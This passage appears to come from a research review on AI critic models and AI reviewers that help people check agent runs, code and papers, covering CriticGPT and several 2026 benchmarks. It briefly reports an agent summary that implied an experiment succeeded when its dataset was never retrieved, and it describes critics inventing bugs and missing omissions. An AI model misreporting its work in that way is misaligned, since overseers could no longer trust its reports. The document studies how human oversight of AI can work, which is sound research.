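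Atlas's main addition is a tree of the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with the reasons it recorded. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window. For making sense of what the run had produced, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window, on a scale that runs to 20. The chat window contained the same information about abandoned directions, and participants could ask the agent for summaries there, but many struggled to find those directions in a long log.

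All of these are the researchers' own ratings. Nobody checked whether they caught more mistakes, and Suh and colleagues say the study doesn't establish better verification accuracy. The nearest thing to a caught error comes from a week when six of the participants used Atlas for their own work. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the intended dataset.

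The tree depends on the agent's own notes, though. The prompts in the paper's appendix instruct the agent to record what it focused on, what it put off and what it ruled out, and one calls for two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible. Some alternatives in the tree may therefore exist because of that instruction. A choice the agent made without noticing, such as deleting every row with a blank, may not appear in the tree.

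## Critic models and the first experiments with human evaluators

A critic model is meant to catch what an agent's own notes leave out. OpenAI built two early ones and tested both with human evaluators. Saunders and colleagues trained the first in 2022 to criticise short summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the second, CriticGPT, which reviews short computer programs. Both models are long obsolete, and the number of flaws they caught is weak evidence of how well critics built in 2026 perform. But these were the first experiments to measure how a list of suspected flaws affects the person reading it.

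### Learning to criticise by imitation

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate people. It criticised short summaries of what a text says on one topic, such as a story's setting. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news).

Labelers produced the training examples in three rounds. In the first, they wrote questions and summaries, and the researchers trained a language model to write similar summaries. In the second, labelers read this model's summaries, marked each as flawed or not, and wrote critiques of the flawed ones. For instance, one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and a labeler pointed out that the setting was a video game. The researchers then trained a model on all the data so far to write both summaries and critiques. In the third round, labelers read 8 to 16 of the model's critiques of a summary and marked which were valid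 and helpful.

The final training set contained about 15,000 critique examples and 42,000 helpfulness judgements for this kind of summary. The model was trained to predict the labeler's critique word by word, given a text, a question and a summary. Saunders and colleagues note as a drawback that a critic trained this way is unlikely to write anything a labeler wouldn't have written.

The same model also learned to answer two yes-or-no questions, whether a summary has any flaw and whether a given critique is helpful. Its answers provide a score between 0 and 1:

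score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The critic always produced a critique, even of a perfect summary, so a low score was the reader's only sign that the summary might have no flaws.

### The 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could think of, with no time limit. The labelers were contractors from the same pool that had written the training critiques. The texts were a few pages long (2,048 to 3,840 tokens), and labelers were told to read only as much as they needed.

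Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six other labelers then worked on the question, two per summary. One of each pair got up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by their helpfulness scores, and the other got none. Labelers with critiques could click a button to copy one into their own list and edit it there.

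Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, labelers without help found fault with 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws or missing content, but labelers also reported more major and critical flaws.

Some of the additional critiques could have been false alarms that the labelers accepted. The misleading summaries provide a check on this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. In one summary, soldiers take away a woman's mother, but in the original text they take her father. The writers later judged whether other labelers had found the intended flaw and which of those labelers' critiques were valid.

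| Misleading summaries | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler found the intended flaw | 27% (±5) | 45% (±5) |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 (±0.07) | 0.96 (±0.09) |
| Valid critiques that raised something new | 0.18 (±0.05) | 0.24 (±0.06) |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The margins are one standard error. The gain of 18 points on intended flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, while the gain in new critiques could be due to chance. Precision hardly changed, but labelers wrote more critiques overall, so the figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labelers missed the intended flaw more often than they found it.

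The help barely changed how long labelers took. Each additional critique went with about one more minute of work. An earlier test, which also varied the length of the list, gives exact figures:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Critiques found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Labelers given eight critiques instead of four took about 26 seconds longer and gained a quarter of a critique on average. The extra time is much less than the four minutes per item assumed for the statistician, but a claim about a three-page text is also much easier to check than one about a 200-step run.

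The experiment also gives weak evidence that people search less on their own when they have a list, which fits the simple model's assumption that u is lower than v. The labelers with help copied about as many critiques from the critic model as the labelers without help wrote in total. If they ended up with 50% more overall, they wrote only about half as many of their own as the other group. The evidence is weak because some of the critiques they didn't write were probably already on the list, so they had no reason to write them.

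A more serious limitation is that the task favours critiques. Labelers had to list flaws, and the aid was a list of flaws with a button for copying them. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to giving a verdict, in which labelers compared summaries and the combined judgement of five unaided labelers counted as the right answer. Critiques written by people made individual labelers significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped this set-up because it needed too much labeling to show an effect.

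On the Alignment Forum, a former colleague of the team behind OpenAI's study calls the test with misleading summaries the study's cleanest, but finds the control for time unsatisfying. The former colleague considers the result a promising sign, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach works for alignment in practice.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether showing labelers where a flaw is helps them. The model supported its critiques with quotes from the summary or the text, and labelers could jump to the quoted passages. The quotes didn't change how many flaws labelers found, but saved them a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest string of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. Showing the location probably helps more in a 200-step run, where a reviewer can't find the right passage by skimming.

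### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

A critique can only help with the flaws it mentions, so Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could recognise bad summaries that it couldn't criticise properly.

The researchers compared the model's ability to recognize flawed summaries with its ability to criticize them by using each to choose between two summaries written by the same model. For recognition, they chose the summary that the model scored as less likely to have a flaw. For criticism, the model wrote one critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and the researchers chose the better summary according to those judgments. If recognition leads to better choices than criticism does, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't contain.

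Summaries chosen through recognition were better than those chosen through criticism, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Criticism worked better when people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but it still seemed to fall short of recognition.

Among the artificial tasks, recognition scored higher on a logic puzzle in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Criticism scored higher on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. Criticism can score higher because, in the test, a person (or, on the artificial tasks, a program) discards invalid critiques, whereas nobody corrects the recognition score.

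Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that labeler's summaries tend to have them, without identifying any particular flaw. The gap on summaries therefore needn't mean that the model conceals flaws. A score based on such a prediction could help the statistician decide which of ten reports to read first, but it couldn't direct her to step 143.

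McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in code, but found cases where critics caught bugs that a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a program, then took the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in around 54% of them. The researchers concluded that such a classifier is not a good enough measure of what a model knows, and left the question to future work.

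### Reinforcement learning on planted bugs

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, learned from ratings of its own critiques instead of by copying critiques written by people. It took a question and the Python code ChatGPT had written in response, and produced comments that were each attached to a quoted passage of the code.

Training usually began with a contractor who edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug. In one example, a function should return n separate empty lists, which the correct code creates with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which looks the same when printed but repeats one list n times, so changing one changes them all. The contractor also explained the bug in writing, as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to catch, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least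 one of three attempts, though they didn't strictly enforce this.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. The contractor gave each critique an overall rating and also rated it from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it caught the planted bug, missed other severe problems or contained an invented one. A second model, called a reward model, learned from the overall rankings to predict which critiques people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored higher.

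Planted bugs make the ratings more reliable. A contractor who knows about a bug can easily see whether a critique mentions it, while one who doesn't may be fooled by an obscure claim or overlook what the critique missed. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. At least in an automated evaluation by GPT-4, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

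But the bugs people plant differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A reviewer who knew only the critic's recall on planted bugs would therefore have trusted it too much on other kinds of error.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's claims more often true, but it could also make its critiques less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time CriticGPT writes a critique.

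The procedure starts by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage of code and comment on it. The critic does this four times, and the reward model scores the four results. The two best go on to the next round. There the procedure removes the ending and inserts the marker again, so that the critic has to find another problem, and it writes four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The procedure returns the one with the highest value of

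reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ, the length modifier, sets how much an additional item is worth.

In an invented example, one candidate critique has two items and a reward-model score of 1.5, and another has five items and a score of 0.9. The shorter critique has the higher combined score, 1.7 to 1.4, when λ is 0.1, but the longer one leads 2.4 to 2.1 when λ is 0.3. The reward-model score still affects the choice, because a critique padded with worthless items would score too low to be selected unless λ were very large.

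McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. They used the setting that averaged four for their main results. Longer critiques were more likely to point out a given bug, but also more likely to contain an invented problem or a nitpick (a small complaint of no use to the reader). Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

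The researchers couldn't say which setting is best for reviewers because finding out would have required repeating the whole process of collecting ratings from assisted contractors at each setting, which was too expensive. The statistician would need 12 more minutes to check five items instead of two, and whether that extra time is worthwhile depends on how often one of the three additional items is the decisive one.

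Newer critics involve the same trade-off. In a later post about reviewers based on its Codex models, OpenAI describes steering them with instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain issues to reporting as many findings as possible. According to the post, CriticGPT influenced this work but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks.

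### What contractors, models and teams caught

The 2024 experiment used contractors who reported a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code and consult manuals. Some worked alone. Others got a form prefilled with CriticGPT's critique, and they could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They mostly kept or deleted comments and less often added new ones. McAleese and colleagues call a contractor working with CriticGPT a human-machine team. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them.

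CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did alone, though the paper shows the rates only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results mainly to their writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to bugs that were hard to spot. They add that one could surely find people who do better than these models.

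Teams caught about as many bugs as the models did alone, but the contractors removed false alarms. Critiques by contractors working alone contained far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than those by models, and the teams' critiques fell in between. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer of both than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high". These rates, too, appear only as bars in a chart.

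OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that contractors, whom it calls trainers, sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing a problem the model had invented. This is over-reliance, though the post doesn't report how often it happened.

The study's best-known figure, 63%, comes from a different set of programs, which contained naturally occurring bugs that ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught.

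| Critique by | Compared with critique by | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Two of these figures round to 63% and are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract reports the comparison with contractors, while OpenAI's post reports the comparison with ChatGPT. Both figures measure how often raters preferred one critique to another, not the share of bugs caught. Ties counted as half, so 50% would mean no preference. The raters were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, so a critique could win without catching anything the other had missed.

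The same caution applies to the second row. OpenAI writes that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but this figure measures how well raters liked their critiques. The model alone did slightly better against unaided contractors than contractors using the model did, though the difference is too small to mean much.

Two further tests come closer to measuring reviewers' verdicts. In the first, McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. They ran an earlier version of CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large subset of them. Whenever it alleged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly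 flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings.

The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much a critique helps the person reading it. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic alleged a problem, and those were probably worse than average to begin with. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because of a false alarm. Still, the result suggests that a critic can direct reviewers to work that was misjudged the first time.

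In the other test, contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a programming-competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions didn't help significantly. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution. An early critic, which had only one attempt at a critique and didn't yet use the search procedure, couldn't spot the errors in the incorrect solutions, so r in the simple model was too low.

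All of this concerns short work. The altered programs in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, a tiny fraction of the trace from a long agent run. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread over many lines, and none of the programs required the critic to look at several files.

### What the control groups had

The control groups in both experiments had no aid. In 2022 they had the text and the summary under review, and in 2024 the code and their usual tools. No group in either experiment received a neutral summary as an aid. Saunders and colleagues say they didn't compare critiques with any other form of assistance, and they suggest that explanations may be more natural for many tasks. McAleese and colleagues compared two critics, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, but not two kinds of aid. Neither paper reports which parts of the work people read, but a later code-review experiment with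 29 developers provides more evidence on this.

In an earlier project on summarizing books, Wu and colleagues gave labelers neutral summaries of a book's sections to help them judge a summary of the whole, but no group received critiques, so the project can't show which aid works better. The labelers also judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized, so a mistake copied from a section summary would have counted as accurate. People who had read the whole book rated the final summaries much lower than labelers rated the summaries at any single stage.

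The two critique experiments show that people find more flaws in short work with a list of suspected flaws than without one. They don't show that a critique helps more than a neutral summary, because a neutral summary might also have helped. A model asked only to describe the altered Python function could write that it "returns n empty lists", which hides the bug. Or it could write, just as neutrally, that the function "returns the same empty list n times", which would alert many experienced programmers. In the 2022 experiment, a second summary of the same text might have mentioned that the soldiers took the father, and a labeler could then have noticed the contradiction.

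Labelers found 27% of the intended flaws without help and 45% with critiques. If we set v to 0.27 in the simple model and still assume that a reviewer recognises a telling detail 60% of the time, we can roughly estimate that a neutral summary would have matched the critiques if it kept the telling detail in about 55% of cases. If it kept the detail in only 25% of cases, as assumed earlier, labelers would have found about 35% of the intended flaws, roughly halfway between the results without help and with critiques.

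## How many decisive flaws current critiques contain

In the simple model of the two aids, a critique beat a neutral summary only if it listed the decisive flaw at least 37% of the time. The assumed rate was 70%. Researchers can measure the actual rate by scoring critiques before any reviewer uses them, and in 2026 several groups did so with much stronger critics than CriticGPT.

### Two ways to score a critique

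One way to measure how many flaws a critic finds is to plant errors in a piece of work and count how many the critic lists. The other is to have experts judge every item on the critic's list. Suppose somebody had planted the deletion at step 143 in the statistician's report. The first method would score her six-item critique one out of one and ignore the other five items. Experts would find four real flaws and two false alarms, but they wouldn't notice that the critique had missed the faulty table in the appendix unless they reviewed the whole report.

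Planted errors measure recall, and expert judgement measures precision. Whoever invents the planted errors decides how hard they are to find and how closely they resemble real mistakes. Some researchers avoid this by using flaws that people have already found, such as bugs that developers later fixed. These flaws are real, but a critic gets no credit for finding new ones.

Neither method shows whether a flaw is decisive. Only some of these studies grade flaws by severity, which is the closest any of them comes to identifying decisive flaws.

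### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten openly available psychology papers, ten in each. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from wrong statistics to conclusions that generalise too far. The models quickly reached the top of the scale on the first batch, so Litvak made harder errors by deleting text as well as altering it. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis needed, and another lost the sentence explaining how its authors had calculated their main outcome.

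Twelve configurations of general-purpose models then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. An AI judge compared their comments with the planted errors. Litvak's leaderboard lists nine of the twelve configurations and both tools. Some of the results were:

| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 |
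| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 |

With only 100 errors, a difference of a few catches between two systems means little. Running the same model three times didn't catch more errors, but combining different systems did. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with errors planted in papers from eight fields, where the best system caught 71.6% and six models together caught 83.3%.

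A reviewer who wanted all 93 would have to read the 3,641 comments that the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard wrote on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. At four minutes per comment, checking one paper would take about 24 hours. Many comments must be duplicates, so merging them would help, but even GPT-5.5's 51 comments would take over three hours.

Nobody knows how many of those comments are false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made 512 comments, and if one comment matched each of the 71 errors it caught, 441 are left over. Some of these probably describe real flaws that were already in the papers. Litvak didn't have them checked, but mentions that general-purpose models produce illogical or invented errors when they review papers.

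The test doesn't measure recall on decisive flaws either, because Litvak didn't grade the errors by severity. Litvak also spread them evenly over the types instead of matching how often each type occurs in real papers, and no one checked all 100 errors by hand. The runs took place between March and June 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now have newer models.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the authors' statement about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data) and their assurance that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information, and the omission could be trivial or decisive depending on the answer.

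The debate argument would lead one to expect this blind spot, since a critic can't quote a missing passage. Litvak cites an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models were given both the original and a shortened version of a document and still did badly at identifying what had been removed. The critics in this test had only the shortened version. They did catch some deletions, and the seven were only those that every critic missed.

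### How 45 scientists rated each criticism

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of precision. It collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's pages on the paper. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

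Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that people and models had made of papers close to the scientists' specialities. They judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its importance as 0 (better left out), 1 (marginal, such as a typo) or 2 (fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper). For criticisms rated 1 or 2, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Finally, they picked out the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

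| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important. GPT-5.2 beat the best human on the combined measure in the last column, and the other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the best human.

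The models were limited to five criticisms, which favours them in that column because a limit encourages leaving out trivial points. Human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 points on average, compared with 4.2 for the models. The best humans received 544 ratings that met all three standards and GPT-5.2 received 259, so a reader who wants every important flaw would still have got more of them from the best human.

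"Important" is also a much lower standard than "decisive". The journals later published all 82 papers, so any flaws in them were either fixable or tolerable to an editor. The sample leaves out papers that went unpublished because of a flaw. When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its importance only 60% of the time.

#### Overlap between reviewers

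Kim and colleagues also asked how often two reviewers make the same criticism of the same part of a paper. One AI reviewer matched 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second human did (25.8%). All three AI reviewers together matched 46.3%. Among the AI reviewers' points, 26% matched no human reviewer's point. Of these, 82% were correct, although they were important somewhat less often than the rest.

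The AI reviewers repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did. When the researchers paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, about 21% of AI–AI pairs matched, compared with about 3% of human–human pairs. If two AI reviewers each make four criticisms, there are 16 pairs, and a 21% match rate would give more than three matches, so their lists may be largely the same.

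This seems to contradict Litvak, who found 20 more errors by adding other systems to the best one. List length probably explains much of the difference. Models limited to five problems tend to name the same obvious ones, while models that write 20 to 70 comments can differ more. A second short critique may therefore add little for a reviewer.

#### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists also left written comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that a model had ignored the norms of the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for omitting information needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the information was missing, but said that CERN keeps it internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. Another 46 comments said a model's demands were too harsh or outside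 the paper's scope. Both kinds of criticism are often accurate, and wrong only about how serious the problem is.

Critics miss real omissions and also report omissions that don't exist. In 37 comments, scientists objected that the model had reported something missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript did so in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to lost detail in the summaries that agents write to make room for more material.

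#### Newer models on the same papers

Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge replaces the scientists. It measures recall, the share of well-supported, important human criticisms that the critic also raises. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 39% and Opus 4.5 reached 38%. GPT-5.4 reached 27% when limited to five items and 42% when allowed up to 15.

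The benchmark's precision figures look too high. It reports 89% precision for GPT-5.2, but the scientists found that 60% of the model's criticisms met all three standards. For Opus 4.5, the figures are 75% and 53%. The two tests may not have used exactly the same reviews, but the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2 suggests that the AI judge is more lenient than a specialist.

### Bugs that developers had already found

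Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested code review agents on real bugs. (This is a different group from the one that planted a fake Python module.) Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the project accepted the change. In the other half, the bug got through and somebody reported it later, so the researchers used the project's history to find the change that introduced it.

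Each agent got the project as it stood at the time, without any later history or any hint that there was a bug. It wrote a review with its findings ranked by severity. Three AI judges then voted on whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

| Model | Bugs found before acceptance | Bugs found afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
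| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

These were among the strongest models available in July 2026, and newer ones have been released since. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the best score rose 24 points in five months. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

The agents also ranked their findings well. Of the bugs they found, 89% were among their first three findings. In the simple model, the reviewer lost a good part of the critique's benefit when a decisive flaw appeared in a randomly ordered list of 20 items. If critics of other kinds of work rank as well as these agents, the reviewer could read from the top and stop early with little loss.

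The second column of figures is more interesting for a reviewer who wants help, because it covers only bugs that human review had missed. Even the best agent missed more than a third of them. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs, but they did not give any human reviewer the agent's findings. The figure follows from how they built the test, which by definition credits humans with every bug in the first half, and the agent adds its 64.2% of the second half.

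#### Where the agents failed

Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, so they rarely failed because they looked in the wrong place. They reported some problem in that file in 80.2% of runs, but the right one in only 56.2%. A reviewer who used such a critique would often open the right file but be told about the wrong problem.

Sometimes the author's description misled the reviewing agent. In one task, the code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do, but a condition in the code did something else, and every model approved it. Agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns, so they usually had no independent check on such claims. In the same way, an agent's final report could mislead a critic of its work.

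Bugs were easier to find if they were visible in the changed lines, and harder to find in large changes. The agents did much worse, by up to 25.5 percentage points, on a further 800 tasks from two private projects at a large company (the paper writes "25.5%", but elsewhere it uses the percent sign for points). Only 23% of bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, but the researchers attribute only about a fifth of the drop in performance to this difference. Another possible reason is that models can't have seen the private code in training.

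CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, because a finding that matches no known bug may still be a real bug that nobody has reported. When the researchers prompted agents to be more comprehensive, the share of known bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found within its first five findings rose by about 5 points. Its lists also got longer, and the study doesn't show how many of the extra items were worth reading.

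### Critiques of agent runs

All of the evidence above concerns papers and code changes. For agent runs, the best evidence on precision comes from *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a collection of AI critiques that people have checked. The runs come from two benchmarks. In one, an agent answers customers of an online shop, and in the other, DA-Code, it cleans and analyses data, much like the agent in the invented example.

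Three critics reviewed the runs one step at a time: GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, the same model with high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then sorted every flagged error into one of three groups.

| Critic | Location and explanation right | Location right, explanation poor | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) | 430 |
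| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) | 453 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) | 248 |
| All | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) | 1,131 |

(The abstract says that the strongest critic got the location right about 88% of the time and the explanation right about 65% of the time. In the pooled counts, the highest figures are slightly lower, at 87% and 60%, and both belong to Qwen3.)

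About half of the critiques were fully correct. Those in the middle group pointed to the right step but misdescribed the problem there. If the complaint in item 4 had been that the agent deleted the blank rows too slowly, the statistician might have looked at step 143, dismissed the complaint and moved on. In the simple model, that would lower c, the chance that she confirms a listed flaw. Or she might have noticed the real problem while looking.

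Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B with high effort had similar precision, but GPT-OSS-120B correctly explained 250 errors in the same runs where Qwen3 explained 148, so its recall must have been about 70% higher. Neither critic's actual recall is known, because the data scientists checked only what a critic had flagged. Pisupati and colleagues chose this design because a full search for errors would have taken much longer than the 20 to 30 minutes that each run already required.

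The critics judged every step without seeing what came next, while the data scientists could read the whole run. In one example, a critic objected to a reasonable intermediate step too early. Item 2 of the invented critique is a similar false alarm. A critic that reads the finished run should make fewer such mistakes, so Counsel may understate what critics can do for a reviewer. Counsel also used open-weight models from 2025, and much stronger ones exist.

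Counsel does not report how severe the errors were. It prompted the critics to flag any error, including inefficient steps, so even a fully correct critique could describe a problem that no reviewer would reject a run for.

### Severe flaws compared with minor ones

Studies that grade severity have mixed results on whether critics find severe flaws more easily than minor ones. In CRBugBench, an agent's odds of finding a bug were 1.9 times as high if the bug was of high or critical severity, with other properties of the bug and the change held equal. An agent that found 50% of the less severe bugs would therefore find about 66% of comparable severe ones.

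In two other studies, AI reviewers also matched a larger share of the important human criticisms than of human criticisms overall. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer matched about 27% of all human criticisms but 36% of those that were correct, important and well supported. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions with human reviews of the same papers. Claude Opus 4.7, playing ten different reviewers, raised 85% of the human concerns, or 88% if major concerns counted three times as much as minor ones.

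The results are less clear in *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which tested five older AI review systems on 600 machine learning papers. The systems found between 20% and 64% of critical flaws, while individual human reviewers averaged 31%. Reviewer2, the system that found 64%, found 47% of minor flaws. But two of the five systems found minor flaws at least slightly more often than critical ones. One of them, TreeReview, found 32% of minor flaws and 25% of critical ones, and spent about a quarter of its effort on presentation.

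#### Why the studies disagree

The type of task partly explains this. A severe bug makes a program crash or lose data, which an agent can often work out from the code. The severity of a flaw in a paper depends more on the field, as the CERN example shows, and even specialists agree on it only moderately often. Instructions also matter. CRBugBench's standard prompt is to report only important findings, and Kim and colleagues' limit of five items has a similar effect. TreeReview uses a branching set of questions about the paper, and Phan and colleagues suspect that systems without firm guidance tend towards surface issues.

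The answer keys also differ. PRISM's key consists of flaws that a human or AI reviewer raised and that a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labeled as valid. A system's own findings can therefore enter the key and count in its favor, which helps systems that list many flaws, such as Reviewer2. The same small model classified which flaws were critical, and its agreement with human experts on this was only fair (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so Phan and colleagues' exact figures for critical flaws are not very reliable.

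Wu's 85% is not directly comparable to the 39% that the same model, Opus 4.7, scored on PeerReview Bench. Wu's ten AI reviewers wrote 94 comments per paper instead of five, and a comment counted as a match even if it only addressed the human concern from a related angle. Opus 4.7 also decided what matched. About 29 of the 94 comments matched nothing that a human had raised.

CRBugBench also suggests that agents have a larger advantage over people on severe bugs than on minor ones, but this may be an artefact. The dataset includes only bugs that were reported, and a severe bug that slips through review will be reported, while a minor one may never be. The missed bugs in the dataset would therefore look more severe than average even if human reviewers were equally good at finding both kinds.

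#### Long lists of small complaints

A critic can find severe flaws more reliably than minor ones and still list mostly minor ones. Suppose a report has one decisive flaw and 20 minor ones, and the critic finds the decisive flaw 70% of the time and each minor one 40% of the time. On average, its list will contain 0.7 decisive flaws and eight minor ones, before any false alarms. Users of a public review tool run by Nguyen and colleagues liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks.

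When an AI critic labels a flaw "major", that is weak evidence that the flaw would change the reviewer's verdict. In Wu's study, when AI and human reviewers raised the same concern, they gave it different severity grades more often than not, and in 70% of those cases the AI's grade was higher. A reviewer can still use the order of the critic's list to decide what to check first.

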